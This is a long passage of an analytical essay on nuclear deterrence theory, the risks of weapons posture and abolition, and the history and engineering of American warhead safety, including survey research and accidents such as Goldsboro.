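On this account, the weapons deter war partly because there is a real chance of a war that nobody wants. Schelling accepted this, and wrote that a government in danger of losing a limited war might aim to keep the risk of all-out war "within moderate limits above zero", and that too much safety could weaken a threat. He also warned against taking comfort from a crisis that ends well, because surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe.

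Some military writers still support the idea. In August 2026, an article in War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, recommended that the United States use Schelling's approach to deter China from attacking Taiwan.

### Whether deterrence can do without the risk

Waltz cited Schelling with approval, but he also required that a deterrent force not depend on firing early after what might be a false alarm, and that its weapons not be prone to accidental or unauthorised use. These requirements seem to remove the element of chance that Schelling relied on.

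Waltz could answer that the uncertainty is about what a leader would choose. An attacker can't be sure that a leader who has just lost a city will reason calmly, and if the attacker would lose everything in retaliation, even a small doubt is enough to deter him. The danger then comes from a deliberate, perhaps irrational, decision made only after an attack. One can read Bundy's uncertainty the same way.

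This reply works for peacetime. Deterrence depends on how much the risk rises when someone commits aggression, so the risk in a quiet year does not contribute to it. For example, the chance that a technician drops a tool and sets off a bomb does not discourage an invasion. Owners could make their weapons much safer against fire, theft and mechanical faults without losing any deterrence, and Waltz and Bundy have no reason to object to this.

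This view works less well for crises, because deterrence does not prevent all of them, as the Cuban missile crisis showed. Suppose the weapons reduce serious confrontations between great powers from ten a century to two, and each of the two carries a one-in-twenty chance of nuclear war. The chance of nuclear war over the century is then almost 10 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but any account that relies on fear of escalation has to include the crises that this fear fails to prevent.

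A government could try to frighten its enemy without the danger by making its forces perfectly controllable and hiding this from the enemy. But Schelling thought that merely saying events might get out of hand would not convince anyone. Waltz's version does not remove the danger of a false belief either, because a leader who might retaliate in anger after an attack might also do so after a false report of one. In *Beyond Waltz's Nuclear World*, Wheeler (2009) concluded that fear cannot support international order permanently, and argued for building trust between nuclear-armed states.

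Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether a loss of human control makes a nuclear threat more persuasive. They asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Everyone first read that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, without openly threatening a nuclear strike. Each person then read one of two explicit nuclear threats from him. In one, Putin would make the final decision to fire, while in the other, an artificial intelligence system would fire automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

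People who read about the automatic system put the chance of a nuclear response to a NATO attack about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They also put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake, when NATO had not attacked, over 13 points higher. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11 per cent of the others. In this sample, the automatic system made the threat both more convincing and more frightening, as we would expect from Schelling's argument.

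The text these people read may have exaggerated the effect, because it said outright that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. When Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence and surveyed about 1,060 other people, the automatic threat still seemed more credible and more prone to accidents, but its effect on support for military action was no longer statistically significant.

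Schwartz and Horowitz also surveyed 117 members of the British parliament, who are close to such decisions. Automating the threat made it more effective, reducing the MPs' support for crossing Putin's line by about 9 points. It made no significant difference to how likely they thought deliberate or mistaken nuclear use would be, although it had increased the public's fear of accidents. They suggest that the MPs may simply have been less certain of their estimates. The experiments measure opinions about an imagined war, so they cannot show how likely a real accident would be.

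The answers also bear on Bundy's claim that declared policies hardly matter. On average, the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34 per cent after the vague warning and at 38 or 39 per cent after an explicit threat, so most of the risk they perceived did not depend on an explicit threat. But no group read about a Russia without nuclear weapons, so we can't tell how much of the 34 per cent came from the existence of the arsenal. Explicit threats affected the public more. In the first sample, the share who thought nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35 to 56 per cent.

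### Whether a conditional intention counts as intent

The American philosopher Gregory Kavka thought that a conditional intention, such as a plan to retaliate if attacked, was stranger than it looked. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka 1978) considers a defender who can prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by intending to harm innocent people in return. His example in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987) is a nation that knows its retaliation would kill many millions of civilians, set back the world's recovery, and perhaps add enough fallout and smoke to destroy humanity.

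Forming the intention to retaliate seems right, because it will probably prevent the attack and save millions of lives. Acting on it would be wrong, because by then retaliation would save nobody. So it can apparently be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do. A good and rational leader may not even be able to form the intention, since she knows that she would have decisive reasons not to act on it when the time came. She would first have to corrupt herself by becoming the sort of person who would take revenge.

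Many philosophers and theologians resist the idea that the intention behind deterrence could be right. Dworkin's *Nuclear Intentions* (1985) discusses the British philosopher Anthony Kenny's argument that if using the weapons is wrong, a policy that depends on being willing to use them is also wrong. The American bishops tolerated possession for a time while condemning almost every use. *The Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), by Sir Michael Quinlan, a senior British civil servant, found that position flawed in practice and in logic. Quinlan accepted deterrence, but he did not think anyone could consistently approve of the weapons and rule out using them. Crisis Magazine's *Making Deterrence Work*, another reply to the bishops, made the point more bluntly, calling a deterrent force an intention "by its very existence".

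The American philosopher David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), denied that every case of deterrence is paradoxical. He thought that under existential deterrence, a nuclear arsenal would frighten an enemy whatever its owner privately intended, so the owner would not need to intend anything wicked.

British practice suggests how nuclear weapons could prevent war by existing. Each new prime minister writes secret orders to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, who open them only if an attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister can order them not to fire. An enemy cannot know which order was given, so a submarine may deter an attack even if the prime minister has already decided against retaliation.

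The difference affects the risk of catastrophe, because a false alarm can set off a plan to retaliate. An owner who had privately resolved never to fire could not start a war by mistake in this way. The risks of accident and unauthorised use would remain, however, and her crews would still be ready to obey a less scrupulous successor.

Nearly all real nuclear arsenals belong to owners who intend to use them if a certain condition is met. These owners are therefore "without intent" only in the sense that they hope the condition will never be met.

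### What the statistics show about nuclear-armed rivals

In 2009 the political scientist Robert Rauchhaus tested whether nuclear weapons prevent war by comparing pairs of states from 1885 to 2000 in which both, one or neither had the weapons. He controlled for other influences such as trade, democracy and distance. War was far less likely when both states had nuclear weapons, but disputes and wars were more likely when only one did than when neither did.

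Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller challenged the analysis in 2015. Taken literally, the earlier estimate implied that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. The number was so extreme because the data contained no war between two nuclear-armed states, and without one the usual statistical model can produce an almost unlimited estimate. Using methods better suited to such data, Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly more or less likely to fight a war than other pairs. They also found that pairs with only one nuclear-armed state had more low-level conflicts but not more wars.

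Their result does not rule out that the weapons have an effect. War between any two given states is rare in any given year, and few pairs have ever had nuclear weapons on both sides, so even a large effect could be hard to detect. A single case can also change the result. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil in Kashmir. About a thousand soldiers died, roughly the number that political scientists usually require before they call a conflict a war.

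Kargil is the standard example of the stability-instability paradox, which the American political scientist Glenn Snyder described in 1965. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel free to fight smaller ones. Rauchhaus thought his results supported the paradox, but Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were no more or less prone to low-level conflict than other pairs.

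The paradox is also hard to reconcile with Schelling's theory. It assumes that leaders trust themselves to keep a small war small, but Schelling's threat works only if they fear it could grow. Both confidence and fear seem to have played a part at Kargil. Pakistan hoped that its weapons would make India accept the loss of territory, and India fought to get it back but kept its aircraft on its own side of the line that divides Kashmir. India was willing to take a larger risk in May 2025, when it struck air and missile bases inside Pakistan.

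States without nuclear weapons have also attacked states that had them. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Waltz held that deterrence does not protect land whose ownership is in dispute, which could explain these cases. Ukraine's entry into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 is harder to explain this way because the region was undisputed Russian territory. Russia had started that war, and the Ukrainian troops went in even though Russia could have used nuclear weapons against them.

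### Whether the long peace is more than luck

Defenders of deterrence often point out that the great powers have not fought a general war with each other since 1945. The historian John Lewis Gaddis named this period the "long peace" in 1986. He credited it partly to nuclear weapons, and also to the division of power between two superpowers and the satellites that let each watch the other. Waltz attributed the peace to the weapons and the two-power system. That system ended with the Soviet Union in 1991, and the great powers have still not gone to war with each other, which slightly strengthens the case that the weapons prevent war.

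The absence of war between the superpowers has other possible explanations. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that memories of the Second World War would have kept them from fighting each other even without nuclear weapons. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), treated the long peace as part of a wider decline in violence. He credited democracy, trade and changing attitudes to war, and gave little credit to nuclear weapons.

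The absence of a general war among great powers since 1945 could also be luck. Suppose such a war breaks out on average once every fifty years, so that the chance in any year is 2 per cent. Even if nothing changed in 1945, there would be about a 19 per cent chance of having no such war between then and 2026. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, examined this possibility more thoroughly in 2018, using records of wars between states from 1823 to 2003. His models, in which the underlying tendency to war never changed, often produced quiet periods like the one after 1945. He estimated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant change.

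In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller found no general decline in how deadly wars become once they start. States began fewer conflicts after the Cold War, but not during it. If nuclear weapons had made states in general more peaceful, we might have expected states to begin fewer conflicts soon after 1945. Bundy and Waltz could reply that they were mainly concerned with wars between nuclear-armed states, and that such wars are a very small part of the record.

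Clauset's failure to detect a change in such rare events does not show that no change took place, and he did not claim that the peace was only luck. But his result does mean that we cannot infer from the absence of a third world war alone how much the weapons reduce the danger of great wars.

Deterrence does not fully explain why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. The United States, for example, did not use any in Vietnam, although North Vietnam had none to retaliate with. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in 1999 that leaders had come to regard nuclear use as something a civilised state does not do, a norm she called the nuclear taboo. Others describe a weaker tradition of restraint, which governments maintain mainly because breaking it would damage their reputation and encourage other states to use the weapons.

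The taboo against using nuclear weapons may be fragile. In a survey that Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, nearly 60 per cent of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians and save 20,000 American soldiers. The public does not make such decisions, but public opinion might not be much of an obstacle to the leaders who do.

A stronger taboo also weakens deterrence. If everyone were certain that no leader would ever break it, nobody would fear nuclear retaliation, so the weapons can deter only while some doubt remains. The taboo might survive disarmament, but it would then have to restrain a government that had secretly rebuilt a bomb and faced no nuclear retaliation. The United States also faced no nuclear retaliation in August 1945, before the taboo existed, and it used both of the bombs it had ready.

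## The view that the danger lies in how weapons are kept

Waltz and the Canberra commissioners disagreed about whether states should have nuclear weapons. Many arms control specialists think that how states keep them matters at least as much, because the same thousand warheads can be far more or less dangerous depending on where a state stores them, who can fire them and how quickly.

Bruce Blair, a missile launch officer in the early 1970s, became one of the best-known supporters of this view. In *Primed and ready*, Blair (2007) urged the United States and Russia to lengthen the time they needed to fire their missiles from seconds to days, then weeks and eventually years. He expected this to remove nearly all the risk of theft, unauthorised launch and launch by mistake. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, writing in the same issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought a declared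 policy could be dangerous too. In December 2002 the US government reserved the right to answer a chemical or biological attack with any weapon it had. Panofsky objected that this gave the United States new reasons to use nuclear weapons.

Panofsky called the world total at the time, nearly 27,000 warheads, "insane", and Blair later helped found Global Zero, a campaign to eliminate nuclear weapons. A person can therefore believe most of the present danger comes from posture and still want abolition. Schelling, who also cared a great deal about posture, thought abolition might increase the danger.

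### Always and never

A government wants its nuclear weapons always to work when it gives a proper order, even after an attack has killed senior leaders and cut communications, and never to go off without such an order. The American political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never problem. Specialists call measures that serve the first aim positive control and those that serve the second negative control, according to the Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications). Top leaders keep the ability to fire to themselves in an assertive system, but pass it down to military officers in a delegative one.

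Preventing mistaken launches conflicts with ensuring that real orders are carried out, because the people who receive an order can't be certain that it is real. Suppose a missile crew gets a garbled message that may be an order to fire. With any given equipment, requiring more proof makes the crew less likely to fire by mistake but more likely to ignore a real order. Better radios can reduce both errors.

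Permissive action links are electronic locks that stop a warhead from arming until someone enters a code. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because allied troops had close access to some of those weapons. The locks make it hard for a thief or rogue officer to set off a warhead, but they also stop a loyal crew from using it if an attack has killed everyone who knows the code. For this reason the US Navy long resisted such locks on its submarines, which can lose contact with the shore. Blair later claimed, and the Air Force denied, that the Air Force had for years set the unlocking codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch.

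Blair also describes an official inquiry in the 1990s that found an electronic back door into the network for sending launch orders to American submarines. An intruder could have used the Navy's own transmitters to send a false order. The Navy responded with radically new instructions for checking that an order was valid. Each extra check makes a false order less likely to succeed but adds a point where a real order could fail.

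Leaders can also give commanders authority in advance. An enemy might attack if it thought killing the president would prevent retaliation, so in the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. Such arrangements increase the number of people who can start a nuclear war. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that states create a particular danger when they let lower-level commanders use the weapons early in a crisis. A commander may then fire even though neither side has crossed a line the other had declared.

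As the Nautilus Institute paper points out, some governments may change their controls on weapons as a crisis develops. If they loosen these controls, an arsenal's good safety record in years without a crisis is weak evidence that it would be safe when war seemed close.

Launch on warning means firing missiles while an enemy attack is still in the air. A government may do this because it fears losing its missiles, since the enemy knows where the silos are and can destroy several of them with one missile that carries several warheads. But the government then has to trust its sensors. In Blair's account, American and Russian warning crews had three minutes to reach a first conclusion about a suspicious signal. They did this almost every day, because satellite launches and missile tests also set off the sensors. If the signal still looked like an attack, an officer had 30 seconds to explain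 the options to the American president, who then had at most 12 minutes to decide. A Russian president had less time, because American submarines could fire from the North Atlantic.

### Ready missiles and stored warheads

The United States and Russia still keep missiles ready to fire within minutes. The American force includes 400 missiles in silos, each with one warhead, and submarines that carry about 970 warheads in total, though some of the submarines are in port at any time. A president who believed a false alarm could launch hundreds of warheads that nobody could call back.

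China, by contrast, long stored its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime and had special procedures for joining them in a crisis. In India, by most accounts, civilian scientists long held the nuclear cores while the armed forces held the missiles. Under such arrangements, a rogue missile crew has no warhead to fire. After a false alarm, mounting the warheads would take long enough that somebody would probably notice no bombs had fallen. However, the country would also be slower to retaliate after a real attack. To deter one, it relies on the enemy's doubt that a first strike could find and destroy every warhead.

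The contrast between these postures may be fading. Kristensen and Korda think most Chinese warheads are still in storage, but that China may now keep a few with its forces and India may keep a few on a single submarine. They stress that both estimates are very uncertain. The US Department of Defense says China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields and practises keeping some units on high alert. No public evidence shows that the missiles in those silos carry nuclear warheads.

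Submarines are one reason for the change. They are hard to find, so a state that has them needn't fire early to save its weapons. But a submarine can't come home to collect its warheads after a war has begun, so it has to go to sea already armed to provide this protection. Kristensen and Korda report that British patrols have grown from 60 or 70 days in the 1970s to between 150 and 200 days in recent years, which may have contributed to accidents and operating errors.

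The United States, by contrast, took its bombers off alert in 1992 and put their nuclear weapons in storage, and the bombers were still off alert in early 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Crews could load the weapons held at the bomber bases within days or weeks, but this would leave the weapons more exposed to accidents and terrorist attacks. That restraint has lasted more than thirty years, which counts against the Canberra commissioners' belief that such measures would not last. However, the United States gave up fairly little, because its missiles stayed on alert.

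New START also limited the number of weapons deployed more than the number that existed. From 2011 it allowed the United States and Russia each 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but it did not limit warheads in storage. It counted each bomber as one warhead and left out shorter-range weapons, which is why SIPRI's totals for deployed warheads are higher.

When New START expired on 5 February 2026, the United States had not replied to a Russian offer to keep observing the main limits informally (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Days later, Russia said it would respect the limits as long as the United States did (Wolf, 2026, Fox News). Much of the verification had already ended. Inspectors made eighteen visits a year before the pandemic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. The visits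 stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

The United States and Russia can now deploy many more warheads without building any. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could raise the number on its silo missiles from 400 to 800, and could realistically add 400 or 500 on submarines over many months. Russia could add about 400 on land-based missiles and 200 to 300 at sea. The federation thinks neither country is likely to load everything it could, but without inspections or shared data each may plan for the worst. A silo missile with three warheads is a more valuable target than one with a single warhead, so extra loading could strengthen the case for launching on warning of an attack. The number of deployed warheads could rise in this way even while the world's total kept falling.

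### What slower weapons would cost

Taking missiles off alert could make theft harder as well as reduce the danger of a hasty launch. According to Blair, Russia had many hundreds of weapons in transit or temporary storage at any time in 2007. Trucks, trains and helicopters carried them between field units and factories thousands of miles apart. Blair argued that a weapon is easiest to steal on the road, and that American money for security at Russian storage sites did nothing to protect weapons in transit. He thought Russia could lock up far more of its warheads if it kept fewer ready for war.

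In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) feared that storing warheads apart from missiles would make a surprise attack more attractive. An enemy could disable a weapon by destroying the missile, the warhead or the means of bringing them together. A store of many warheads is an especially good target, and inspections to confirm that the warheads are still there also reveal their location. In a crisis, each side might start loading its missiles for fear that the other was about to. Strategists had spent decades learning how to avoid frightening an enemy in this way, and Schelling did not want governments to discard that knowledge hastily.

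A state with nuclear-armed submarines hidden at sea can make its land-based missiles slower to launch, because it could still retaliate after losing them. A state that depends on a few storage sites lacks this backup. China seems to have been in a similar position, and Kristensen and Korda think it is now deploying warheads to strengthen its ability to retaliate.

### A race to rebuild

Schelling's argument against abolition begins with what it means to have the bomb. In 1976, two years after India tested a nuclear device, he asked whether India had the bomb. He compared India to Switzerland, which did not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. He concluded that having the bomb is best understood as a schedule of how many weapons a government could produce, and how soon. In this sense, a state that dismantled its last warhead would still have the bomb, because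 it could build more after a delay.

Schelling doubted that inspectors could find all the material for new weapons, since the plutonium for one bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. He thought a responsible government would keep some available and assume that other governments were doing the same. If a major war seemed likely, the former nuclear powers would hurry to rebuild their weapons. The first to succeed might bomb its rivals' laboratories and stores, or threaten to do so unless they admitted its inspectors. Each government would foresee this and have reason to start early. Schelling imagined disarmed states with "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and targets already chosen, so that "any war could become a nuclear war". He also noted that nuclear weapons did not exist in 1939 and that the war that began that year led to their development.

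Even if he was right that abolition would make nuclear use more likely, it might still make a global catastrophe less likely. A rearmament race would begin with a handful of weapons, while the mildest of the simulated famines requires a hundred detonations. Suppose, for illustration, that a nuclear war were twice as likely in the disarmed world but only a tenth as likely to reach a global scale. The chance of a global nuclear catastrophe would then be a fifth of what it is in the armed world. This advantage would shrink if states had kept thousands of plutonium pits or if the war lasted long enough for them to rebuild large arsenals.

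The American writer Jonathan Schell thought the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons could help keep the peace. In *The Abolition* (1984) he proposed weaponless deterrence, in which states would destroy their warheads but keep the means to make more. No world police force would enforce the agreement. Each government would comply because it knew that if it cheated, its rivals would rebuild too, and nobody would gain from the agreement's collapse. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books found this idea too vague. Under Schell's plan, the time between a decision to use nuclear weapons and the first strike would grow from minutes to weeks or more, giving governments time to discover a mistake or change their minds.

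Schell and Schelling both expected disarmed states to be able to rearm, but they disagreed about how much a head start would matter. Schell (2008), in *A Powerful Peace*, thought people greatly exaggerated the danger that a cheat could bully the whole world, while Schelling thought the first few weapons might be decisive.

Weaponless deterrence depends largely on whether the slower state could still rebuild its weapons after the faster one had struck. If it could, the faster state would gain little by cheating and might face retaliation within weeks. If it could not, both sides would want to strike first. Weaponless deterrence therefore needs factories and stores that can survive an attack, just as ordinary deterrence needs missiles that can. But inspectors must know where these sites are to catch cheating, and an enemy can target any site they know about. A government that hid its factories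 to protect them would appear to be cheating.

Schell later put more weight on political will. In *The Power of Abolition*, he granted that the capacity to build the weapons "can never be entirely erased", and that if a great power such as Russia broke the agreement, other states could do nothing to stop it except rearm. He also wanted governments to keep taking steps "below zero" after the last warhead had gone. If these included destroying pits and weapons-grade material, they would weaken a deterrent that relies on rebuilding quickly. Schell complained that other writers listed the dangers of a disarmed world without weighing them against the dangers of the present one. Schelling complained that supporters of abolition had not studied the dangers of a disarmed world at all. Both criticisms seem fair, but neither man estimated the difference in danger between the two worlds.

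### What has to exist

A warhead requires nuclear material and the knowledge of how to use it, but a country can have the knowledge without the material, or the material without a warhead. The dangers differ at each stage. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and kept the highly enriched uranium. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium and has never built a bomb. Many other countries have engineers who could design a simple weapon but no material for one.

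| What a state has | What could go wrong | What could reduce the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge only | A slow race to build weapons during a long war | Better relations between states |
| Nuclear material | Theft, or a faster race to build weapons | Destroying or diluting the material |
| Warheads in storage | Accidental detonation, theft, or a rush to load missiles in a crisis | Dismantling the warheads |
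| Warheads on missiles ready to fire | Launch after a false alarm, or unauthorised launch | Making the missiles slower to fire |

"The mere existence of nuclear weapons" could refer to any of these except knowledge alone. A warhead in a bunker can explode by accident, but nobody can launch it within minutes of a false alarm. Abolition would remove both dangers, but states could still race to rebuild their weapons. A race is also possible while arsenals exist, because states without warheads could rush to acquire them. The risk of a race is a reason to give up the arsenals only if keeping them makes a race more likely or more destructive than giving them up would.

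## Whether accidents with the weapons can be made negligible

People who blame the danger on posture think careful owners can make accidents too unlikely to matter. Sagan, drawing on the theory of normal accidents, doubted that anyone could guarantee this forever. American weapons engineers have given their answer in numbers, so we can check their claim.

### What a safe warhead has to do

In a nuclear warhead, conventional explosive surrounds a core of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. To produce a full nuclear explosion, the firing system has to set off the explosive at several points at almost the same time, so that it squeezes the core evenly. Stray electricity might trigger the firing system. A fire, a fall or a bullet might set off the explosive at one point, and even an uneven squeeze might release some nuclear energy. Even without a nuclear reaction, the explosive can scatter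 plutonium if it burns or blows up.

In early American bombs, crews kept the core apart from the explosive until shortly before use. From the late 1950s, factories sealed the core inside, which made the weapons quicker to use but meant that a plane crash could involve a complete bomb. At first, officials were unsure how much risk to accept. According to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, an early Pentagon study assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It proposed limiting the yearly chance of such an explosion to one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for the less powerful atomic bombs.

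The present limits are much stricter. They define a nuclear explosion as one that releases more nuclear energy than four pounds (1.8 kilograms) of TNT. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* gives three requirements:

- If something sets off a weapon's explosive at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds must be no more than one in a million.
- In normal storage, transport and handling, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion must be no more than one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
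- In a crash, fire, lightning strike or other accident, the chance must be no more than one in a million each time.

The limits for normal conditions and accidents are called the Walske criteria, after the Pentagon official Carl Walske, who set them out in a March 1968 letter.

Engineers at Sandia, the American laboratory responsible for the weapons' safety systems, soon found they could not show that existing weapons met these limits. When they burned and crushed the parts, circuit boards melted and shorted, switches closed, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead touched. So they developed a new design, called enhanced nuclear detonation safety, which began entering the stockpile in 1977.

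In this design, a barrier keeps electricity away from the parts that can start a nuclear explosion. Two switches called strong links block the openings in the barrier. Each stays off unless it receives a complicated pattern of pulses that lightning or a short circuit would almost never produce. A person has to enter the pattern for one strong link, while the other responds to the motion of a weapon on its proper flight path. The warhead also contains a weak link, a part it needs to explode, which fails early in a fire or crash. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) compares the weak link to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which melts long before the steel around it.

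The engineers reach one in a million by multiplying the failure rates of the two strong links, each below one in 1,000. Nobody can confirm this figure by testing complete systems. Wolfgang estimates that such testing would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than a weapons programme ever makes. The multiplication also requires the two links to fail independently, and Weaver, himself a Sandia engineer, accepts that this becomes harder to ensure as a design grows more complex.

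### What the limits add up to

If all 12,187 warheads in the world exactly met the limit for normal conditions, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion over their whole lifetimes would be about 12,187 in a billion, or one in 82,000. If a warhead lasts thirty years, that is roughly one in 2.5 million a year. A serious accident to one warhead each year, with a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion, would raise the total to about one in 700,000 a year. That is hundreds of times smaller than 0.1 per cent a year, the lower of the illustrative risks used earlier.

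A 1987 Sandia history of weapons safety states the standard differently, as a one-in-a-million chance per year for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). That matches Walske's limit for normal conditions if a weapon lasts ten years. But his limit for accidents applies to each accident, so the yearly risk also depends on how many accidents happen.

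The figure of one in 700,000 assumes that every country's weapons are as safe as American ones are supposed to be. The limits apply only to the United States, which owns about two fifths of the world's warheads, and most of the other eight governments publish nothing comparable. The limits also cover only malfunctions before the weapon receives a signal to prepare for firing, and leave out rogue officers, thieves and mistaken orders.

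The limits are also design requirements, not measured rates. Suppose there is one chance in 100 that the analysts have overlooked a flaw, and that the flaw would turn one accident in 1,000 into a nuclear explosion. The chance of an explosion per accident is then at least one in 100,000, ten times the limit, however good the rest of the analysis is. In a chapter of *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (Ahn, Davydov and colleagues, 2015), Elise Rowan argues that such analyses may not account enough for human error. Most of the work is secret, so outsiders can't check it.

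### What has gone wrong so far

As far as anyone knows, no accident has ever caused a nuclear explosion. The one that came closest may have been near Goldsboro, North Carolina, on 24 January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up in the air and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled out the pins that kept one bomb's electrical generator from starting. The bomb then behaved much as it would have over a target. Its parachute opened, its timer ran, its batteries came on, and when it hit the ground, a switch sent the signal to fire. Only one other switch, which the crew had left on "safe", stopped the signal from reaching the detonators.

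The other bomb's parachute did not open, so it never completed the arming sequence. But the impact turned the same kind of switch to "armed" and also damaged the electrical contacts inside it. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes Sandia engineers who counted "some 30-some incidents" in which such a switch had been operated by mistake.

Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, reviewed the accident in 1969. He concluded that this type of bomb "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne-alert role in the B-52", according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). The bomb had four safety devices, but one did not work in the air and the aircraft's break-up defeated two more, so multiplying the devices' separate chances of failure would have badly understated the danger.

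Two later crashes scattered plutonium over a wide area. In January 1966 a bomber collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, Spain, and the conventional explosive in two of the bomber's four bombs went off. Two years later, another bomber crashed near Thule, Greenland, destroying all four bombs on board. Workers spent four months removing about 6,700 cubic metres of contaminated ice, snow, water and wreckage. The day after the Thule crash, the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air.

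Missiles in silos had accidents too. In September 1980 a repairman near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy wrench socket, which fell about 70 feet, bounced and pierced a Titan II missile's fuel tank. Fuel vapour exploded eight and a half hours later, killing one man and throwing the warhead out of the silo. Rescuers found it intact. The warhead was the missile version of the B53, one of four types of weapon that Sandia had identified in the 1970s as needing urgent attention.

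The Pentagon counts 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons from 1950 to 1980, and none since. If each accident had a chance q of causing a nuclear explosion, the chance of no explosion in all 32 is (1 − q)³². This falls below 5 per cent only if q is above about 9 per cent. The record is good evidence against a chance as high as one in five, but it is consistent with either one in fifty or one in a million.

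The journalist Eric Schlosser, who wrote a history of nuclear accidents, disputes the official count. In Drollette (2023), *Interview with Eric Schlosser*, he says that 16 of the 32 accidents could not have caused a nuclear explosion, for example because the bomb had no core. Leaving those out would raise the 9 per cent to 17 per cent. But he also obtained a Pentagon document that lists about 1,000 accidents and incidents between 1957 and 1967 alone. Many were trivial, but the official list omits one of the worst accidents he found, in which burning fuel engulfed a hydrogen bomb under a fighter at Lakenheath in England. If a hundred of the events on the longer list could have set off a weapon, the 9 per cent would fall to about 3 per cent. The longer list therefore suggests that the weapons were more robust than the official list implies, but that people handled them less carefully.

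Experts have also been too pessimistic. Weaver describes an early study that estimated a 100 per cent chance every decade of an accidental nuclear explosion among atomic bombs carried on aircraft, but no such explosion happened.

### The Drell panel and the changes that followed

Many weapons in service during the Cold War predated the Walske criteria. In 1974 a Sandia vice president warned that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed refitting or retirement. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission mostly delayed, according to the National Security Archive (2022). By 1990 only half the stockpile had the modern electrical safety design.

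In December 1990, a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell reported to the US House of Representatives on the safety of American nuclear weapons. The panel used more detailed computer calculations than earlier experts had, and found that some warheads were more likely to cause an accidental nuclear explosion than people had believed. *Nuclear weapon safety*, a summary of the panel's conclusions, warned that the government would have to modify or retire most of the stockpile to meet modern safety criteria.

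The panel wanted the modern electrical design in every weapon. For bombs and cruise missiles carried by aircraft, it also wanted fire-resistant cores and insensitive explosive, which is very hard to set off by accident. It was also concerned about the Trident II submarine missile, because its W88 warheads contain ordinary explosive and sit around a rocket motor whose fuel can explode.

The United States reduced the danger largely by changing how it handled its weapons and by retiring old ones. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Mello, 1995), a review written for an advocacy group, describes most of the changes. The Navy stopped loading Trident missiles into submarines with the warheads already attached. Bombers came off alert, and their weapons moved from runways to bunkers. The government was also retiring the weapon types that still lacked the modern electrical design. Earlier, Defence Secretary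 Dick Cheney had banned crews from loading one type of nuclear missile onto alert bombers in peacetime. The W88 warhead kept its ordinary explosive because insensitive explosive is heavier and less powerful, and the Navy saw no gain in safety from switching.

Mello concluded that engineers had solved the problem of accidental nuclear explosions but not that of scattered plutonium. Drell himself came to oppose redesigning the nuclear parts of the warheads for extra safety. New designs would need nuclear tests, which he feared would make it harder to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

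These changes support the view that the danger lies in posture, but they depend on people following the new rules. In 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a bomber without noticing that they carried nuclear warheads. The bomber flew to Louisiana, where the missiles sat unguarded for hours. The Pentagon does not count this as an accident, because nothing burned, broke or exploded. The next year, a fire destroyed cables leading to a missile in a silo run from a base in Wyoming, and nobody noticed until a maintenance crew opened the silo five days later.

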